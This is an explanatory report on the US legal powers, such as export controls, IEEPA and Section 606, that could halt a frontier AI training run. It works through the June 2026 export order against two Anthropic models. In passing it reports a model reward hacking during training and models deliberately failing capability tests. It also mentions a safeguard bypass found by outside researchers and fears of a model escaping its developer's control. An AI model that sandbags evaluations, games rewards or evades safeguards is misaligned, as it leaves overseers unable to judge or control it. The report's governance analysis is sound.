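# Domestic legal authority to stop a frontier AI training run

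## What a halt order is and what it would have to stop

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority or court to stop or suspend a frontier AI training run. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside an AI model by passing data through it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and training one can use tens of thousands of specialized chips at once.

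Whether a government can lawfully issue a halt order is unsettled. Developers have paused their own training, and governments have restricted models after release. But most of the laws an official might use to stop a run already under way were written to deal with exports, wartime production, the electricity supply, or privacy. How far those laws apply to a training run depends on what has to stop, who controls it, and what counts as stopping.

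### Inside a training run

The chips are accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They sit in a data center, which supplies electricity, cooling and the fast network that lets them work as one machine. The run produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture (its design), make up the working model. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy.

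Because the chips work in lockstep, one failed GPU can bring down the whole job. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training clusters, cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Engineers save checkpoints so that training can resume where it left off. A checkpoint contains a copy of the partly trained model, the state of the optimizer (the bookkeeping that steers each adjustment), and the seeds of the random number generators.

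A training run that stops and restarts from its last save loses little work. At Llama 3's scale, with a save every half hour, each failure meant repeating about 4,096 GPU-hours on average, or a quarter of an hour for the whole cluster, according to *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing. The system in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) saved about every five minutes, and *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the time for a save to under ten seconds on models of up to 40 billion parameters. A pause is therefore an ordinary event in engineering terms. An operator with a little notice can save first and lose almost no work, so the expense of a halt lies in the idle hardware.

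Several companies are usually involved in a training run. At a Texas site still under construction in July 2026, Vantage is the builder, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the user, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Crusoe develops and operates a second Texas site for OpenAI, through Oracle. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists that site's power supply as a mix of the Texas grid (ERCOT) and large on-site gas generation, so an order to the grid operator alone might not shut it down.

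The developer controls the code, the weights and the credentials that start and stop the job, so it can halt the run cleanly. Suppliers have blunter options: a chip owner can withdraw the servers, a site operator can power them down, and an electricity supplier can cut the current. None of them can prevent the developer from resuming the run from a checkpoint on another cluster, if it has access to one that is large enough.

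### Pausing, forbidding, deleting, blocking

"Stopping" a model can mean four different things, and an authority with power over one may have none over the rest.

Pausing a run means suspending the computation and keeping the checkpoints. Forbidding its resumption is a separate act. A paused run can restart from its last checkpoint at any time, so the ban has force only if somebody can tell whether the chips are running again. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), mentions two cases that suggest how little outsiders may see. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly), and in April it froze the environments it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company disclosed neither until August. A "pause" can also cover less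 than it seems to. That same month, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security controls but continued development.

Deleting the weights goes further, but nobody can yet prove to an outsider that it has happened. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem because an ordinary run spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and leaves numerous checkpoints, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A deletion order can still work if the company obeys it honestly, but a suspicious regulator or rival state would have little evidence to check.

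Blocking deployment keeps a trained model from users but does not stop training. The US order of June 2026, for example, cut off access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. The developer of a blocked model can still train it further and use it internally. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sees this as a reason to act earlier. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few, so a government that waits until training ends has far more hardware to watch. Acting earlier requires officials to recognize a dangerous model before it is finished, and Barnett concedes that nobody currently knows before training what capabilities a system will have.

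### The parts of a halt power

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a "Halt", meaning a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to bring one about on demand. A domestic halt power is one legal piece of that capacity. Perez takes such powers apart along four dimensions, on the view that a switch is only a device, while stopping is a legal and institutional practice:

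- *Technical affordances* are the physical possibilities: what someone can interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what collateral harm.
- *Interruption authority* is the power to order the stop, under what conditions and over whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence or signals that justify it.
- *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts in making, checking or contesting the decision.

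Perez designed the scheme for AI agents already at work, and compares them with an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway. A training run fits none of these neatly. Halting the computation is about as safe as stopping an escalator, but knowing when to halt it is much harder. Everyone nearby can see a rider caught in the steps, whereas the evidence about a half-trained model comes largely from tests that the developer designs and interprets. Perez also cites experiments in which models deliberately failed capability tests, so even the developer may misjudge what the model can do.

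A halt order also needs a duration and terms for lifting it, and aviation offers the most complete example. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 with immediate effect, before anyone had established the cause, but let planes already in the air land. The order applied to US operators and anyone else flying the model in US airspace, and it set no end date. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, when a further directive specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The case shows every element of a halt power: who may order the halt, against whom, on what trigger and evidence, for how long, and on what terms work resumes. The comparison is weakest on the trigger, because the FAA could cite two crashes, while a government worried about an unfinished model would probably have only test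 results and forecasts.

Perez proposes emergency orders for AI that name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows a fresh need. The orders would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them, and those affected would get prompt review. The proposal concerns agents in operation, but none of these terms is specific to them.

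### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

AI law contains few binding stop requirements so far. Perez examined forty instruments: laws and government measures from the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam, international texts, technical standards, and companies' own safety frameworks. A binding stop requirement could be a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a capacity to halt built into the system. Perez also recorded what the stop would act on. Seven instruments qualified, not counting measures against a single user.

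| Instrument | What someone may or must stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A high-risk system in use; the market availability of systems and general-purpose models |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee's use of a system after changes that remove its capacity to label AI content |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Illegal output; a service whose provider refuses to correct violations |
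| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026) | A service with a major security threat, or whose provider refuses corrections |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system or service, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | A breach of safety duties, which may mean ceasing to provide the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A system after a serious incident; for older systems, on a finding of serious risk |

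Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The EU act also has the only binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model underneath such systems, and it concerns the model's availability on the market. Perez lists no binding provision that targets model development. The texts that do are voluntary: the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

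The provisions are incomplete even for running systems. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume. They often let the company judge whether it has crossed the threshold for stopping, and almost all depend on the company's knowledge of its system. No instrument in force covers the processors or the power supply, two of the places where an outsider could most easily interrupt a training run.

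Thirteen of the forty are US state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one entry makes the result seven out of twenty-eight. More important, Perez included only instruments whose core task is governing AI, and left out laws regulating older activities that now involve AI. The survey therefore excludes general statutes on exports, emergencies or electricity. It is good evidence that AI-specific law is limited, but it doesn't show what a determined government could do under other laws.

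### The test run

Applying those other powers to one hypothetical case, the test run, makes them easier to compare. In the test run, a US developer is on day 60 of a planned 120 days of training an unreleased frontier model on 100,000 accelerators at a leased site in Texas. The developer has some foreign investors, and some of its staff are foreign nationals. No international body has made a formal finding that the model meets a trigger that would justify a halt, such as a demonstrated dangerous capability.

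The site draws about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other overhead. This is modest by current standards. Epoch AI surveyed 99 major AI data centers and found sites ranging from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. It also found that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

At an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $6 million a day (100,000 accelerators × 24 hours × $2.50). By day 60 the developer has spent $360 million of an eventual $720 million. If a sudden stop loses a quarter of an hour of work, the developer loses $62,500. A 30-day halt costs $180 million if the developer must keep paying for idle chips, so the length of an order matters far more to the developer than its abruptness. All these figures are illustrative.

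*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo from before September 2025, sorted existing US powers by whether they could help control AI hardware, the creation of models or their dissemination. Its short answer to whether those powers together could provide comprehensive oversight was "no". Stopping one training run is a smaller task than overseeing an industry, and for that task it is more useful to sort the powers by what they apply to. Most apply to a product, a transaction, a site or an offense, and few apply to training itself.

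The test run has no product on the market. Its largest transactions, for the chips and the lease, are mostly complete, although foreign staff still work with the technology every day and payments are still due. The site presumably has its permits, and nobody has alleged an offense. An official who fears what the model will be able to do on day 120 may therefore have to base an order on an engineer's nationality, a power connection or the origin of some training data, none of which has much to do with that fear.

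## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to force two frontier models out of service worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls this the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy. The same statute also covers what a developer shares with its own staff, so it could apply to a model still in training.

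### From an item to a license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" goods and knowledge, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike earlier export statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

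Most legal arguments about AI models depend on the Act's definitions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title (2021). An *item* is a commodity, software or technology. *Technology* includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a manufacturing process can be an item, just like a machine.

An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a *deemed export*. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India who holds a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. The term also covers companies and other bodies not organized in the United States.

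Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* rule, a *release* occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either orally or in writing. Using a password or key to cause a release also counts. But the bureau's *Export* rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the definition of a deemed export.

An export of this kind is illegal only if it needs a *license* and the exporter has none. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations. It also has "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted items when the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a forbidden use, such as making missiles or biological weapons.

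Even when they export nothing, US persons, including companies, need a license to "support" work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Institute for Law & AI explains that support covers any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist those ends. BIS added the military-intelligence controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) and proposed extending them to a wider set of military and intelligence users in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024).

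Writing any of these controls into the regulations takes time, but BIS can act much faster by sending an *is-informed letter*, which notifies one company that a stated transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies at once, there is no public comment period, and the letter normally stays private. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

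In the best-known earlier case, the government told Nvidia on August 26, 2022 that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use there. Nvidia warned investors that the requirement might delay the H100's development. Within days the government authorized the transfers needed to finish it, and that October BIS published general rules on advanced chips. The episode is a precedent for the speed of the Anthropic order and for an export letter that could disrupt unfinished work, but a poor one for the order's breadth, since the Nvidia letter concerned physical goods bound for two named countries.

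### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

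Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to either fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

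At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report. The requirement covered deemed exports and applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

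The restriction covered foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. On its face, it did not apply to American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching off both models for everyone worldwide. Officials could have foreseen this. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different kind of reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

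Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

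Those tests are the most specific evidence from either side, but Anthropic, whose product was offline, ran them itself, and they cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. But he said BIS had not done the analysis itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce body.

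Hoefer sees two possible standards behind the dispute. Under an incremental-risk standard, a model warrants control only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability standard, having the dangerous ability is enough, whatever other models can do. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard but hardly at all under the second. The capability standard is easier for officials to apply and lets them act before a capability has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

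Commerce eased the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

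Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that the June 30 letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no provision for a hearing or appeal.

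Accounts differ on whether the June 12 letter is public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the government had not disclosed the order, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Bloomberg published it on June 16. Commerce did not release the letter, and Rasser still described it as not officially public on July 23. But Reuters had seen a copy by June 15, and Bloomberg reported its contents and quoted its main sentence on June 16. The order's terms and the two legal provisions it cites are therefore well established, even without an official text.

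### Is a model controlled technology?

On June 15, before Bloomberg's report, Rozenshtein wrote that the order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". The regulations cover intangible technology, the deemed-export rule covers foreigners in the United States, and BIS can act by letter. Rozenshtein also noted that the strength of the case depends on what the government is controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, or any use of the running model.

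The weights fit best, because they are a definite thing that someone can copy and send abroad. Under President Biden, Commerce put some model weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. The weights' absence from the list doesn't invalidate the order, because the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited applies to any item subject to the regulations, listed or not.

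A harder objection concerns the definition of technology. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick did not identify such an item. The firm believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The government could reply that under the statute technology "includes" such information, so the term may also cover other kinds, and that software is an item in its own right.

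If the weights count as software, though, showing them to a foreign colleague in the United States might not be an export. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, and weights resemble object code in that a machine can run them but no human can usefully read them. Sending the weights abroad would still be an export.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker, because an item is published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 but had never released the weights.

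### Is a prompt a release?

Most people affected by the order never had access to the model's weights. They only sent prompts to a server and received answers. The order can apply to them only if that exchange counts as an export of the model.

The regulations and past practice both suggest that using Fable 5 over the internet does not involve an export. The user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is unclear what technology the exchange reveals. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies rely on these opinions widely and that they remain on the bureau's website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

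Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities this way. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of the model, providing them gradually transfers it. The Harvard essay responds by again drawing a comparison with object code. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations don't treat access to object code as a deemed export.

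Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead base its case on the model's outputs. If a model writes out information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyberattacks, that answer is arguably technology, and the user has plainly received it. This is the most natural way to apply export law to a dangerous model. But it would justify controls on particular outputs, whereas Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the models as a whole. To justify the blanket ban as a preventive measure, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous outputs. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

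### From military intelligence to everyone abroad

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a license for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two further groups, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so requiring a license comes close to a ban.

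A model that is unusually good at hacking would interest a military intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the finding some factual basis. Because diversion can run through third countries, a control that covered only China would also be easy to evade. But the order treated a nurse in Canada and an Anthropic engineer with a British passport as diversion risks, with no evidence about either. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

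The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. It suits the government's purpose in that it allows interim controls, including by telling a person that a license is required. But those controls apply to technologies identified under § 4817, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, through a process that must involve several agencies and include a notice-and-comment period.

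Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed it. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. Kessler gave a partial answer a month later, testifying that the order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. Such review may be unnecessary for is-informed letters in general, but that argument is much weaker for a letter that relies on the emerging-technology provision, unless the government had properly identified the technology earlier.

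The provision's exception for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers raises a lesser objection. Even if it covers Fable 5, the exception only relieves the secretary of any duty to require a license for such sales and does not forbid requiring one.

Critics can also cite the Act's statement of policy, under which officials are to use export controls only to the extent necessary. In the same statement, Congress recognized that one country's controls work less well on items widely available from foreign sources, so Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities is relevant. But Congress wrote these as general aims, and a court might hesitate to set aside a security judgment because of them.

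The legal case for the order is respectable as a basis for keeping the weights in the country, arguable for keeping them from foreign staff, and poor for keeping foreign customers from using the models. The order's main practical effect was on those customers. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued, but Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled on the legal theory. Commerce could have built a firmer case by publishing a control based on stated technical parameters. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's existing holding category for items not yet on the main list.

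### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the gap over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. It was still pending at the end of June 2026, the latest date for which its status is clear, so it gave Commerce no authority for the June order.

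Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is fair evidence of what the House thought, and it is consistent with the bureau's advisory opinions. It is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and a vote in 2026 cannot change what Congress meant in 2018.

If enacted, the bill would give future orders against foreign users a much stronger legal basis, but it would add less to the government's power over training. A foreign company renting American chips to train a model could need a license, and perhaps so could a foreign employee who logs in to a US cluster from abroad. The bill would not change the position of a US developer whose American staff train on chips in Texas.

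### The test run under a license requirement

Suppose that on day 60 of the test run, Commerce sends the developer a letter modeled on the one to Anthropic. The unfinished model has no users, its checkpoints have never left Texas, and nothing has been exported. Running the computation doesn't disclose information to anyone, so the letter can only apply to people involved in the run, which in practice means the foreign nationals on the staff.

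From that evening the developer would need a license before giving those employees the weights, the training code or unpublished technical data about the model. Permanent residents could keep working, but engineers on work visas who diagnose failures, adjust the training data or read the test results would lose access to the systems they work on. The government may have its strongest case for restricting the code, because the deemed-export rule clearly covers source code, while the status of weights is open to argument. Technicians who service the servers without seeing what is on them would probably be unaffected, because the bureau does not treat potential access as a release.

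Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If the developer paused the run for a week to reorganize its shifts and permissions, the idle chips would cost $42 million at the test run's assumed rate of $6 million a day. If it couldn't continue without its foreign staff and stopped for 18 days, the length of the Anthropic order, the cost would be $108 million.

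But the pause would be the developer's choice, or a consequence of who it had hired. Anthropic had to shut out all users because it could not tell which were foreign, but an employer knows, or can quickly find out, the immigration status of its staff and can restrict individual accounts. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force, although training a classifier is a far smaller job than training a frontier model.

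A developer staffed only by US persons could ignore most of the letter. It could finish the remaining 60 days of training, test the model, and use it internally. It could give the weights to another American company whose staff were all US persons, since an "in-country transfer" under the Act means a transfer within a foreign country. It could also sell access to US persons if it could reliably verify who they were. Without a license, however, it could not send the weights abroad, hire a foreign researcher to work on them, or, on Commerce's theory, serve foreign customers.

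The controls on support by US persons apply to activities and need no export. BIS could use an is-informed letter under those rules to order an all-American company to stop some piece of work, but only if the work assists one of the listed ends, such as a biological weapon or a foreign military intelligence service. BIS could therefore step in if the developer were training the model for such a service. A general-purpose model with no foreign customer is a long way from that, and reading "support" to include anything that a foreign spy might one day steal would turn the rule into a license requirement for most advanced research in the country.

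The trigger for export controls is also poorly suited to stopping a training run. Export law covers the risk that a foreign power or a weapons program might obtain something. An official who feared that the model would escape its developer's control on day 120 of the run, or help an American criminal, would have to present that fear as a risk of export, and even if this succeeded, the training would continue.

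Export controls therefore give Commerce leverage over the developer but no direct power to halt the test run. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies stay outside the voluntary review process in the president's June 2026 executive order. A developer that has spent $360 million on half a training run will usually want to sell the result worldwide, and Commerce can threaten to restrict those sales before the model exists. The developer might well agree to a pause that Commerce could not lawfully order.

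## Emergency statutes and the Defense Production Act

Emergency statutes and the Defense Production Act come closer than export law to covering the computation itself. The emergency statutes let the president prohibit some activities, and the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders, including orders for computing time, before anyone else's.

### Declaring an emergency

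Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, notifies Congress, publishes the declaration in the Federal Register and names the statutes whose powers the administration intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending an emergency over the president's objection usually takes two-thirds of both houses.

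The Act does not define "national emergency", and courts rarely second-guess a president who finds one. A declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, each with its own conditions, but it confers no general power to give orders. A president who declared an AI emergency on day 60 of the test run could therefore still lack the authority to stop it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has been the sole or main basis for most emergency declarations, accounting for 65 of 71 in a count that the Institute for Law & AI cites.

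### The conditions in IEEPA

IEEPA is the usual basis for economic sanctions, and its wording would suit a halt order well. It lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" covered transactions, which include using property as well as selling or transferring it. Since 2001 the president has also been able to block property during an investigation, which resembles a temporary pause. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

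IEEPA is hard to use here because everything in it depends on a foreign element. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. If officials fear that the test run's model will escape its developer's control, the danger is domestic. They would have a better argument if they had evidence that foreign spies were about to steal the weights. An emergency of roughly this kind has existed since April 2015, when President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity directed from abroad.

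A foreign country or national must also have an interest in the transaction or property. The statute normally doesn't cover a deal between two American companies over American property, even if the deal is dangerous.

Finally, IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict personal communications or the import and export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether model weights sent abroad would qualify. Weights are files of numbers that nobody reads for their content, unlike the films, posters and news feeds that Congress gave as examples, but the exception applies in any format. The exception matters less for a halt than for an export ban, because it protects information crossing the border and the test run's checkpoints have never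 left Texas.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner. The statute allows the president to "regulate" importation, and the administration interpreted this to include taxing imports. The Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. The majority distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, according to the Paul, Weiss law firm's memo *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

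The ruling undermines a halt order less than it undermines a tariff. The majority considered it significant that Congress listed many powers in IEEPA but left out tariffs. The list does include "prohibit", so a president who forbids a transaction is using the statute in the ordinary way.

But the Court's reasoning could still hurt the government. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political weight. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and the remaining three in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. A developer therefore could not count on the doctrine, but it could point out that all six justices refused to find a vast power in a vague phrase, and that a halt order would rely on the vague phrase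 foreign "interest".

A legally doubtful order can also stay in effect for months while courts review it. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put their own rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A halt order that survived for a quarter of that time would outlast the 60 days left in the test run.

### Do foreign investors bring the run within IEEPA?

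The developer in the test run has some foreign investors, and the government could argue that they have an interest in everything the company owns, including its chips and checkpoints. IEEPA refers to "any interest", which the Treasury's sanctions regulations define to include indirect interests of any nature. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, reasoning that foreigners who stood to benefit from its property had enough of an interest in it.

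The case against is stronger if the investors hold ordinary minority stakes, because shareholders have no title to a company's equipment. When the Treasury sanctions people, it also automatically treats a company's property as blocked only if they own at least half of the company. If one foreign shareholder were enough, the president could use an emergency declaration to run nearly every listed company in the United States, which is the kind of result the majority in the tariff case would not accept without clearer words in the statute.

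The answer could change with the terms of the investment. A foreign fund that owned some of the accelerators, held a lien on them, or had prepaid for a license to the finished model would have an interest in the particular property the government wanted to control.

IEEPA would apply much more clearly to the funding. If a foreign fund had promised the remaining $360 million in installments, the president could block the next payment because a foreign national would be a party to it. The developer might then have to stop for lack of cash, but the order would not forbid it from continuing with money from American investors.

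### Foreign customers of cloud providers

IEEPA applies more clearly when a foreign company trains a model on rented American chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which relied on the 2015 cyber emergency. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any transaction with a foreign entity that could produce a capable model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Institute for Law & AI describes the aim as both tracking such training and preventing the purchase of computing power for it.

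The proposed rule is not binding, and President Trump has since rescinded Executive Order 14110, but IEEPA does not depend on either. If a foreign laboratory were renting the Texas cluster, the president could declare or invoke a suitable emergency and prohibit the American provider from continuing to serve it. The order would plainly cover a transaction with a foreign national, and the provider could comply by withdrawing the servers. This is the closest to a true halt order of the IEEPA uses considered here, but it would not apply to the test run, whose developer is American.

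The Institute also suggests making cross-border sales conditional on safety evaluations. An American laboratory, for instance, might have to pass one before selling subscriptions abroad. Like an export license, this requirement would affect the developer's revenue from the model but would not restrict its training.

### Section 606 and the radio problem

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 does not require a foreign interest. Under subsection (c), the president may close any station for radio communication after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president may also shut down any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The government may also take over the equipment.

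Computer chips emit radiation in that range because their clocks run at billions of cycles a second. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks "device" could arguably include most of the computers and data centers used for AI. The navigational condition is much harder to meet. Congress added it in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might steer by American radio signals. Nobody can navigate by the faint electrical noise of a server rack from five miles away. The Institute raises the possibility of applying the provision to AI systems that can aid navigation, but this confuses a model's ability to plan a route with a transmitter's usefulness as a beacon. The Institute considers the provision unlikely to be used this way and says doing so would be unprecedented.

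A data center may also contain real radio equipment, such as Wi-Fi or a satellite link. The president could shut that equipment down without meeting the navigational condition, but the accelerators would keep running because they communicate by cable.

Subsection (d) allows the president to close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, so a general emergency is not enough. The government might argue that a training cluster is such a facility because its chips constantly exchange signals by cable. That reading would extend a provision meant for telephone and telegraph networks to almost any building with computers. The provision applies more naturally to the fiber line into the site. Cutting that line would lock out remote staff and anyone trying to copy the weights over the internet, but engineers in the building could continue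 the run if the training data were already on site.

### Title by title through the Defense Production Act

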